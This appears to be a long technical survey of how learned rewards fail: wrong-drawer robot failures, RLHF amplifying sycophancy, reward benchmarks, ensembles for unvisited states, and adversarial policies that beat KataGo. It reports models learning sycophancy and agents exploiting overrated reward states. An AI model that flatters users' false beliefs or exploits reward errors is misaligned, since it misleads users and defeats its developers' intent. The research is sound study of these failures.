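$$A_{\text{all}} = w\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{other}}, \qquad w = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{other}}}$$

The initial policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so w is 0.17. The AUROC was .539 against wrong-object failures and .914 against the others, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850. If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. Over 20,992 attempts by the second initial policy and the policies trained from it, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not (AUROC .372), yet the overall AUROC was .813.

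Changing the instruction showed that Robometer's scores depended on the action requested but did not favor the correct drawer. With the instruction "pick up the cup", scores for the drawer attempts dropped almost to zero. With the instruction to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged .75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged .60.

### Which behaviour training makes more common

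An AUROC of .539 against wrong-object failures is poor, but on average Robometer still scored them slightly below successes. They multiplied anyway, and the reweighting rule from Gans's example explains why. To derive that rule, write τ for one attempt, r(τ) for its learned reward, and λ for the weight on the KL penalty. The policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

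Define a new policy by reweighting the initial one:

$$\pi_\lambda(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]$$

Solving this definition for r(τ) and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy.

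Now group the attempts by outcome. If p₀(c) is the initial frequency of outcome c, its new frequency satisfies

$$\frac{p_\lambda(c)}{p_0(c)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\lambda}]} \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\lambda}$$

The approximation holds when λ is large, which means weak optimisation. An outcome then becomes more common if its mean reward exceeds the mean over all attempts.

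On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes a mean score of .64, wrong-object failures .61, and all attempts .32, so the other failures averaged about .18. As a rough illustration, if every attempt received the mean score for its outcome and λ were 0.5, reweighting would raise successes from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, and lower other failures from 69% to 47%.

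This can happen even when the reward model scores every success above every failure, because the error is in how it ranks the failures. Opening the wrong drawer is no better than achieving nothing, and may be worse, yet it scored more than three times as high. A test that only compares successes with failures can't detect this error.

Under stronger optimisation, the exponential puts more weight on the highest scores, so an outcome's mean score matters less than its share of those top scores. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler setup, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise inputs to a frozen policy. In one run on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. Anyone tracking the success rate would have noticed this problem, but it is harder to notice under milder optimisation of the same reward because successes rise along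 with wrong-object failures.

The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size. Reweighting the initial policy's 512 attempts to match the reward gain from Robometer training predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failure by 7.2. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. But for a control reward based on a success classifier, the formula predicted a 33-point rise in success, and success rose by 16 points after training. Reweighting can only change how often the initial policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas fine-tuning also creates new ones. The drawer training also held each update near a target KL divergence, which differs from subtracting a penalty from the reward.

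### A check that needs only the initial policy

The rule refers to nothing but the initial policy's attempts and their scores, so engineers can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues set out four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

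The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the studies, against 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator or a person watching the videos can supply the labels. On the 120 physical trials of the initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a mean score of .59, compared with .10 across all trials, so the check would have flagged the problem from real footage as well.

The last step requires judging which outcomes a failure would replace. On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so its score is compared with the mean over all of them. In a second task, the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block beside a decoy cube. The initial policy picks a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target, and its score is compared with that of successful stacks. Robometer happened to score stacks from the second position higher,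 whichever of the near-identical cubes the robot used, so the check predicted trouble only when the decoy was in that position.

| Task and placement | Learned reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, competing attempts | Wrong-object rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | .61 | .32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer | Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | 14% → 25% |
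| Drawer, second initial policy | Robometer | .70 | .34 | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Robometer | .67 | .55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | Robometer | .52 | .73 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red or blue decoy | Robometer | about .45 | .67 | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | 20% → 0% |

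The prediction was right in all nine studies. In the five that the check flagged, the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than the simulator's reward, and in the other four it produced no more. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The other two were for the Robometer studies from the two drawer policies, where the researchers first established the effect.

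That record is impressive, but it depends on choosing the right comparison. In the seventh row, wrong-object stacks averaged .52 and all attempts .34. An engineer who applied the drawer version of the rule would have flagged the reward, but training removed every wrong-object stack. The choice was even harder for the mixed-decoy placement. When the near-red decoy was considered separately, the basic formula wrongly predicted that the target's share of stacks would fall. Luo and colleagues got the right answer by pooling the two decoys' scores, reasoning that the policy makes one choice of position for both. Someone who doesn't understand how a policy trades one behaviour for another may not know which mean to use.

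The check also depends on identifying the type of failure in advance. If nobody had separated wrong-object failures from the rest, an average dominated by attempts that made no progress would have hidden their high scores. Watching the highest-scoring failures before defining the categories would be an easy precaution. The check also cannot detect behaviour that the initial policy never produces, such as the spinning Reacher arm. Training a fresh agent on the reward might reveal it, but that requires a full training run.

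### Putting the other objects back

Optimising more gently does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint. Scoring each attempt under both the correct instruction and one naming the wrong drawer, then subtracting one score from the other, did not help either, because ranking attempts by the difference put wrong-object failures above successes.

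The method that worked removes the evidence behind the undeserved score. After each simulated attempt, the program restores the recorded state for each of the eight frames, moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, renders the frames again, and passes them to the same Robometer model. An attempt that opened the upper drawer by mistake now looks like one that opened nothing. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the mean for successes fell only from .64 to .61.

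Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points. Training on the simulator measurement had about the same effect. In the stacking placement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and no wrong-object stacks remained. On the physical arm, the policies succeeded as often as the Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer less than half as often, in 10.8% of trials.

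Two controls help explain why. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not remove the fault. The second control was a cruder rule that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. Training on it cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because the initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes.

The repair needs no outcome labels, but it does need a simulator that can restore its state and a list of the objects that the instruction names. Because the reward is computed from a scene with every other object back in its place, it can't penalise a robot for knocking one over, a drawback that neither task would expose. This did no measurable harm here, since the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose about as much under the re-rendered reward as under the simulator measurement, but it could matter a good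 deal in a crowded kitchen.

The study covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and hardware trials of one task. It used small, specialized policies, so it is unclear whether the check would work as well for a general-purpose robot policy, which can fail in many more ways.

### The same condition in language models

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains its growth during training with the same reweighting. Suppose a prompt contains a false claim and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. With only two groups, one group's mean exceeds the overall mean exactly when it exceeds the other group's. Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore spreads if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than corrections. For any strength of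 optimisation, the change is

$$p_\lambda(\text{agree}) - p_0(\text{agree}) = \frac{p_0(\text{agree})\,p_0(\text{correct})}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where m is the average of exp(r/λ) within a group. The product of the two initial probabilities is largest when the model is undecided. If it agrees with the false claim only 1% of the time, the product is .01 instead of .25, and a modest difference in reward changes little.

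To see how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on 30–40% of prompts. They then applied best-of-n selection to a different model's answers. Sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the model was told whether to agree or correct, the 30–40% figure describes a bias in the reward models and can't be used to predict how many prompts would go wrong in a particular training run. Best-of-n selection is also a gentler test than reinforcement learning, so the drawer experiments add useful evidence.

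The bias starts with the raters, but they can choose agreement more often than correction without creating it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in mean reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The log-odds are 0.41 and −4.6, which average about −0.09 when weighted. The one strong preference for a correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement, so the learned reward slightly favours corrections. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt.

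They also derive the smallest correction that stops agreement from growing. Subtracting a constant κ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m_agree by exp(−κ/λ), and the two groups balance when

$$\kappa = \lambda \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

If that number is negative, no penalty is needed. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the initial policy does. This is a theorem about an idealised optimiser, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the minimal penalty in training. The penalty also requires a program that detects agreement, and a policy trained against that program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

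### What benchmark scores predict

Developers choosing an existing reward model usually consult a public benchmark, which reports accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best of more than 100 models scored 84%. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with results in best-of-n selection, where the reward model similarly picks one answer from several.

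Benchmark scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that performance can drop significantly if the reward model and the policy come from different families of base model, so the top-ranked reward model may be the wrong choice. This fits the drawer results, because a reward's usefulness depends on how it scores the outputs of the policy it will train, and a benchmark contains other models' outputs.

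*R-Align* (2026) gives a counterexample. Two language models that act as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, perform about equally well on three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter model under the same conditions. The reward climbed steadily in both cases. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the model kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed. One pair of judges can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that judges with similar accuracy can lead to opposite results. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests rewards against individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the quality of trained policies than other benchmarks' scores do. So far, only its own experiments support this claim.

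Part of the difficulty is that accuracy counts all ranking errors equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, which raises the probability of answers that score above the current average. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, an answer's log-weight grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big)$$

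The factor π(y) gives common answers an advantage. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.19, so the mediocre answer's weight grows about 15 times as fast as the best one's. Shang and colleagues prove that training can then stall around the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time. A learned reward that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this stall and can improve the policy faster than the true reward would.

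Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the initial average generally does not gain probability, so how far below it scores seldom matters, unless it is the best answer. The same paper proves that errors on initially improbable answers have a negligible effect over a fixed amount of training. The maximum initial probability the proof allows shrinks exponentially as training continues, so these errors are harmless only if optimisation stops early enough. The proof is therefore consistent with Gans's example, where an answer with an initial probability of 2% took over.

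Shang and colleagues used these results to build accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely harm. These measures usually correlated better with the trained model's performance than plain accuracy did, although the correlation could still be weak.

### Measuring agreement with an expert

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is a ranking measure for engineers who write or adjust a reward by hand. It compares an expert's choices between pairs of runs with the order that the reward's returns imply. A related check for driving rewards uses choices on which people broadly agree. If P pairs match and Q pairs conflict, X₀ pairs are ties only under the reward, and Y₀ only for the expert, then

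$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the Reacher reward that set the arm spinning, which was 96.6% accurate, would score .93. The coefficient therefore misses the same errors that accuracy does.

The coefficient can still help people who would otherwise be guessing. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad. All 11 saw 15 pairs of video clips, the expert's choices, and the returns their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63%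 of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors were 18 and 20 points. The six also reported a lower workload, although they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

Muslimani and colleagues then turned the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of matches and conflicts with a smooth function of the difference in returns. The usual cross-entropy loss keeps growing as a prediction gets more wrong, so a few mislabelled pairs can strongly affect the fit. Soft-TAC levels off, so pairs that the model gets badly wrong have little effect. This helps when those pairs are rater mistakes, but it is a serious drawback if they are the only clips of a crate in front of a fire exit.

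The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where shorter lap times were preferred. Agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy. The differences were not statistically significant in Lunar Lander (70% against 50% success) or in two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper. Agents trained with either loss also did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop forward, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, compared with 2,540 with the true reward.

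Muslimani and colleagues prove that a reward minimises the Soft-TAC loss if and only if it ranks every pair in the dataset as the expert did, assuming noise-free labels and the limit where the smooth function becomes a step. Many rewards can meet that condition and still rank runs outside the dataset differently from one another.

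## Checking states the policy does not visit

Comparisons constrain a learned reward only in the states that the clips show. The training loss has one term per comparison, and each term depends only on the rewards along the two clips compared. If no clip shows a crate in front of the fire exit, the reward for that state could be −20, 0 or 11 without changing the loss. If the reward were a table with one number per state, training would leave that state's number at its initial value. A neural network fills such gaps by extending patterns from the states in its data. That often works, but the data can't be used to check the result. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robot rewards that must carry over to new settings, warns that a reward fitted on part of the state space may give arbitrary or misleading values to states outside it.

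Collecting more clips from a policy that already behaves well helps little. Such a policy rarely reaches a bad outcome, so the extra clips mostly show the same good states.

### What good behaviour reveals about the reward

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an observer who tries to infer an agent's reward from its actions alone. If the agent takes the same action every time, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others would explain its behavior, but so would an equal reward for every action. Watching for longer can't show which is correct. The paper extends the argument to any agent whose average regret per step shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which action such an agent prefers, but no method guarantees that the error in the other rewards will shrink.

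A better guarantee requires an agent that makes informative mistakes. The paper assumes that the agent chooses action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q is the return from taking that action and then acting optimally. The larger β is, the more strongly the agent favours the better action. The agent is still learning, so its own estimates of Q start out wrong and improve with practice. The observer infers Q from how often the agent took each action in each state, after fixing one constant per state by convention.

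The theorem bounds the observer's total error over time, weighting each state by the square root of the share of time the agent spent there. Dividing out that weight gives a bound on the error in a single state after N(s) visits:

$$\frac{1}{\kappa(s)}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N(s)}} + \frac{f(N(s))}{N(s)}\right)$$

L grows only logarithmically with the number of states, actions and steps. The function f limits the total error in the agent's own estimates over its visits to the state, and κ(s) is the probability of the action the agent takes least often there. With a hundred times as many visits, the first term is ten times smaller. The theorem gives no bound for a state with no visits, and it includes a state's error only once the agent has tried every action there.

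The factor κ(s) matters even in states that the agent visits constantly, because the more reliably the agent picks the best action, the less its behaviour shows about the alternatives. In a state with two actions whose values differ by 1, an agent with β = 1 picks the worse action 27% of the time, and 1/(βκ) is about 3.7. With β = 10, it picks the worse action once in 22,000 visits, and 1/(βκ) is about 2,200.

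The theorem concerns observed actions, not comparisons, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that its model of choice doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning. But comparisons have the same weakness as observed actions, because raters who never see an option give no information about where it should rank.

### Why errors in unvisited states matter

An error in the reward for a state the policy does not visit can still do harm, partly because training changes where the policy goes. In Gans's example, the worst answer began with a probability of 2% and came to dominate under strong optimisation. The best reason to worry less is the proof by Shang and colleagues that errors on initially improbable answers hardly affect a limited amount of policy-gradient training. But this result applies only relative to a particular initial policy, because an answer that is improbable for one language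 model may be common for another.

Developers often want to reuse a learned reward when they train a larger policy or move a robot to a different warehouse. A new policy performs poorly at first, so it spends its early training in states that the old policy no longer visits. A different warehouse also contains states that the old policy could never have reached.

Planning agents use the reward, or a value function trained on it, in states they have only imagined. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) bounds the resulting error. Let z be the state that a sequence of actions would really produce and ẑ the planner's prediction of it. If the learned reward changes by at most K for each unit of distance between states, and errs by at most ε on correctly predicted states, then

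$$|\hat r(\hat z,a) - r(z,a)| \;\le\; K\,\|\hat z - z\| + \varepsilon$$

Suppose K is 1, ε is 0.01 and the prediction drifts by 0.02 per step. After 20 steps the bound is 0.41, of which 0.40 comes from the drift. A reward model that is accurate on real states can therefore give a planner inaccurate rewards for states predicted many steps ahead.

A low reward can also shape behaviour without the agent ever receiving it. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) examines which states engineers should label with rewards when they can label only a few. In CliffWalk, one of its test tasks, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff and receives a large penalty for falling. The best sets of labels include states next to the cliff that lie off the agent's path, because the trained agent still depends on the rewards there being low. One of the paper's training methods gives unlabelled states a reward of zero, which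 makes these labels even more important because a fall would otherwise carry no penalty.

### Fifty unvisited states

An unvisited state can easily rank highest because of error in its learned reward. Suppose the best visited state has a learned reward of 1.0, which is correct. Another 50 states are unvisited and have a true reward of 0, but the learned reward for each has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each unvisited state has only a 2.3% chance of scoring above 1.0, but the chance that at least one does is about 68%. The highest of the 50 has an expected score of about 1.12, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. When an unvisited state scores above 1.0, an agent that can reach all the states would choose one with a true reward of 0 over one with a true reward of 1.

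One remedy is to average the scores of an *ensemble*, a set of reward models fitted separately, usually on different resamplings of the data. Averaging changes little in visited states, where the data make the models' scores similar. In unvisited states the errors partly cancel, though less so when the models share the same errors.

| Reward model | Standard deviation of error | Expected highest score of 50 | Chance that it beats 1.0 |
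|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.50 | 1.12 | 68% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| Average of five, errors with correlation 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 22% |
| Average of very many, errors with correlation 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 11% |

Five models with independent errors nearly eliminate the problem. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance of failure is still about one in five, and adding more models only halves it. Their errors are likely to be correlated when the models share an architecture and data. If the door frame at the fire exit looks like the shelf, all five models may score it highly.

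The expected highest score also rises with the number of unvisited states. With a million unvisited states instead of 50, the average of five fully independent models has an expected highest score of about 1.09, which is again above the score of the best visited state. Camera images allow far more than a million states, although errors on different images would not be independent of one another.

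### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. That agent has an advantage because the reward keeps changing as the agent learns. If the agent reaches an overrated state, clips of that state can enter the next batch of comparisons and correct the score. Later, the reward may become less accurate in states the agent no longer visits, and the agent's performance won't reveal the error.

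McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, removed this advantage. They fitted a reward in the usual way, froze it, trained a new agent on it from a random starting policy, and measured the new agent's true return. Borja Ibarz and colleagues had run a similar test on Atari games in 2018 and described it in only half a page. McKinney and colleagues devoted a study to it, varying the conditions to find what causes failure.

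Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The true reward depends on forward speed, with a deduction for effort. A program used this reward, with some randomness, to choose between short clips in 2,000 comparisons. The experimenters varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps by changing how long it trained between batches of comparisons, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they fitted ten rewards and trained five fresh agents on each reward.

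Longer training improved the original agents and made the fresh agents worse, so anyone who judged the rewards by the original agents' performance would have picked the wrong one. The clips may explain why, since nearly all of those from 8 million steps showed fast running, whereas those from 1 million ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the 8-million-step reward fitted the fast running too closely and gave poor guidance about how to get there. A fresh agent needs that guidance because it starts out flailing. The study didn't test this explanation directly, for example by adding clips of slow running to the 8-million-step data.

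The second experiment shows the problem more clearly. The agent moves on a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and it earns reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the clips showed little of the outside room. With a single reward model, some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. In some runs, the reward model had assigned a higher reward to a state in the outside room than to any state in the inside room. When the experimenters averaged five reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as its original.

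Weak training can't explain the failures in the two rooms, because the grid was small enough to compute the fresh agent's policy directly from the reward. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, so the usual evaluation would have shown almost no benefit. The result matches the calculation for 50 unvisited states, but the two-room grid is an easy case because its overrated states came from random variation between networks, which averaging removes.

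It is uncertain how far these findings extend. In a smaller grid with one room, longer training didn't harm the fresh agents, even though the learned reward moved away from the true one by a standard measure of distance. McKinney and colleagues also note that training the original agent less and using ensembles, which both worked in their small experiments, may not work at a larger scale.

Two later papers repeated the test, with mixed results. One of them, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), froze the learned rewards for two simulated walking robots and trained new agents on them from scratch. On the two-legged walker, the new agents usually did slightly worse than the original agents, which had trained alongside the reward. This suggests the reward had somewhat overfit to the original agents' data. On the four-legged robot, the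 new agents sometimes did better than the originals, particularly with the paper's own method, which also trains the reward model on how the environment responds to actions.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* corrected rewards using human preferences, then tested them by training new agents. These agents performed nearly optimally in simulations of traffic control, blood-sugar monitoring and pandemic policy. However, the blood-sugar agents performed worse when training ran much longer than it had during the correction process. The paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as in that process. This is sensible for someone who needs a working policy, but the reward still contains an error that further optimisation can exploit.

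### After the episode ends

Most datasets omit, by design, the state after an episode ends, because recording stops when the robot completes its task or fails. Designers usually intend the reward to stay at zero from then on, but the comparisons contain no evidence of this. In the warehouse example, we saw that subtracting a constant from every reward can make the robot stop at the dock. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains how the same gap in the data can make an agent run for ever.

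A *loop* is a stretch of behaviour that starts and ends in the same state. Without discounting, if some loop has a positive total reward, the agent can repeat it without limit and will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent's reward falls without limit for as long as it continues, so it will end the run somehow, even by failing. A delivery robot whose learned reward gives 0.02 for each lap between two aisles would get more reward from 51 laps than from a delivery worth 1.

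Knox and colleagues argue that such errors are common because raters judge clips by how good the decisions were, not by adding up rewards. A clip of a robot taking the best available route looks good even if the robot earns no reward within the clip. If raters choose this way, the fitted function approximates the *advantage* of each action, which is its value minus the value of the best action in that state. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every other action.

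Using the exact advantage as a reward would leave the best policies unchanged, with or without discounting, because the best behaviour would total zero from any state and anything else would total less. A fitted advantage is only approximate, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether it is off by a constant. The best action might score 0.02 in one state and −0.02 in another, and these errors can add up when the agent goes round a loop many times.

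The experiments covered 1,080 runs in 90 small grid worlds, and a program generated the preferences according to the advantage model. In 75 runs, using the fitted function as a reward gave a different result from taking the highest-scoring action in each state. In 73 of those runs, the sign of the highest-scoring loop's score correctly predicted which approach would do better.

The remedy is to extend the clips past the end of the episode with repeated steps in the final state, each with a reward of zero. Some comparisons are then between a finished run and one that is still going, so the data partly constrain the missing constant. In the grid worlds, this moved the highest action scores closer to zero, especially with more comparisons, but not all the way. Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing often remains. They also suggest that this problem may partly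 explain why researchers often give every episode the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

A clip that stops in the middle of a run leaves a similar gap, and raters fill it with what they expect to happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows one step left, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. The person prefers the step left because they wrongly believe that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge, close to the treasure. If the agent knows that the edges don't connect and interprets the choice as a comparison of the clips' advantages, it will infer a large reward at the left edge, mistaking the person's belief about an unseen state for something the person wants.

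Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by its rewards plus a separate estimate of what comes next:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Training fits both r and V to the rater's choices, but the agent uses only r, so the rater's false belief about the left edge does no harm because it goes into V. Even when the rater's beliefs are wrong, r provably recovers their preferences over complete courses of behaviour. The proof assumes that the rater expects any clip to have only a temporary effect on the future. That assumption seems to fit poorly when a clip ends in permanent damage, which is where a correct reward would matter most.

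### A Go program confident in lost positions

Results from small simulated tasks may not apply to highly capable systems, whose evaluators train on far more data. The board game Go provides a harder test. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and was much stronger than the best humans. Its value function estimates the chance of winning from any position. The true reward is exact, since the rules determine who wins.

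Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. When KataGo played without looking ahead, the first version won by tricking it into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick with a simple rule, a second version learned to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The second version won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

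This adversary lost to human amateurs but beat KataGo by reaching positions that KataGo misjudged. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

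KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from such positions. This worked against Wang and colleagues' original adversary, but after further training that adversary won 47% of games against the improved program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested stronger defences, including one that alternated nine times between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

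| Defence | New adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from known positions, May 2024 | Captures a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |

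The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing power that went into the defended program. A third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that program too.

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but defences learned from one variation transferred poorly to the next. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore these positions. This is still a hypothesis, because they inferred it by ruling out the type of network.

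The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. An adversary that can query the program and train against it also has a stronger incentive to find errors than an ordinary opponent, but an agent trained on a learned reward has a similar incentive, because its training favours any state that the reward overrates. The Go results suggest that neither excellent average accuracy nor a few examples of each known failure is likely to remove the errors such an agent could find.

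### Agents that stay close to their data

Some agents behave well even when their rewards are completely wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents offline, meaning on recorded behaviour with no chance to try new actions. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On some recordings of Hopper, the one-legged robot, agents trained on these rewards hopped better than the policies that produced the data. A few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

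The explanation lies in how offline methods treat the unknown. They are *pessimistic*, which means that they give low values to actions that lead away from the recorded data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves a problem with a constraint that nobody wrote down. With r̃ for the wrong reward and F for the visit counts, the agent behaves as if it had to

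$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{s,a} \tilde r(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a) \le 0$$

where c is 1 for any action in a state that the data doesn't contain, and 0 otherwise. The constraint applies to the whole future. An action may appear in the data and still break the constraint if the recording stopped soon afterwards.

In one small grid-world example, a key gives a reward of 1 and lava gives −1. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent looks for a place where it can stay within the data indefinitely, so it reached the key with all three wrong rewards, while an agent that only imitated the recordings failed.

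The theorem has three conditions. The data must cover what the best policy does, the training method must be pessimistic enough, and every policy that stays within the data and does well under the wrong reward must also do nearly as well as possible under the true reward. Li and colleagues call this last condition *positive data bias*. It holds when an expert produced all the data. It also tends to hold when recordings stop after a failure, because longer recordings then show better behaviour.

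The protection against wrong rewards disappears when the recordings lack that length bias. Every HalfCheetah recording had the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. On one dataset that mixed mediocre and expert running, performance fell as the reward became less accurate. On varied recordings of Hopper and a two-legged walker, wrong rewards generally led to worse policies than the true reward, because agents could stay within the data in many ways. The training method also mattered, and CQL, a popular one, failed almost completely on the walker with wrong rewards.

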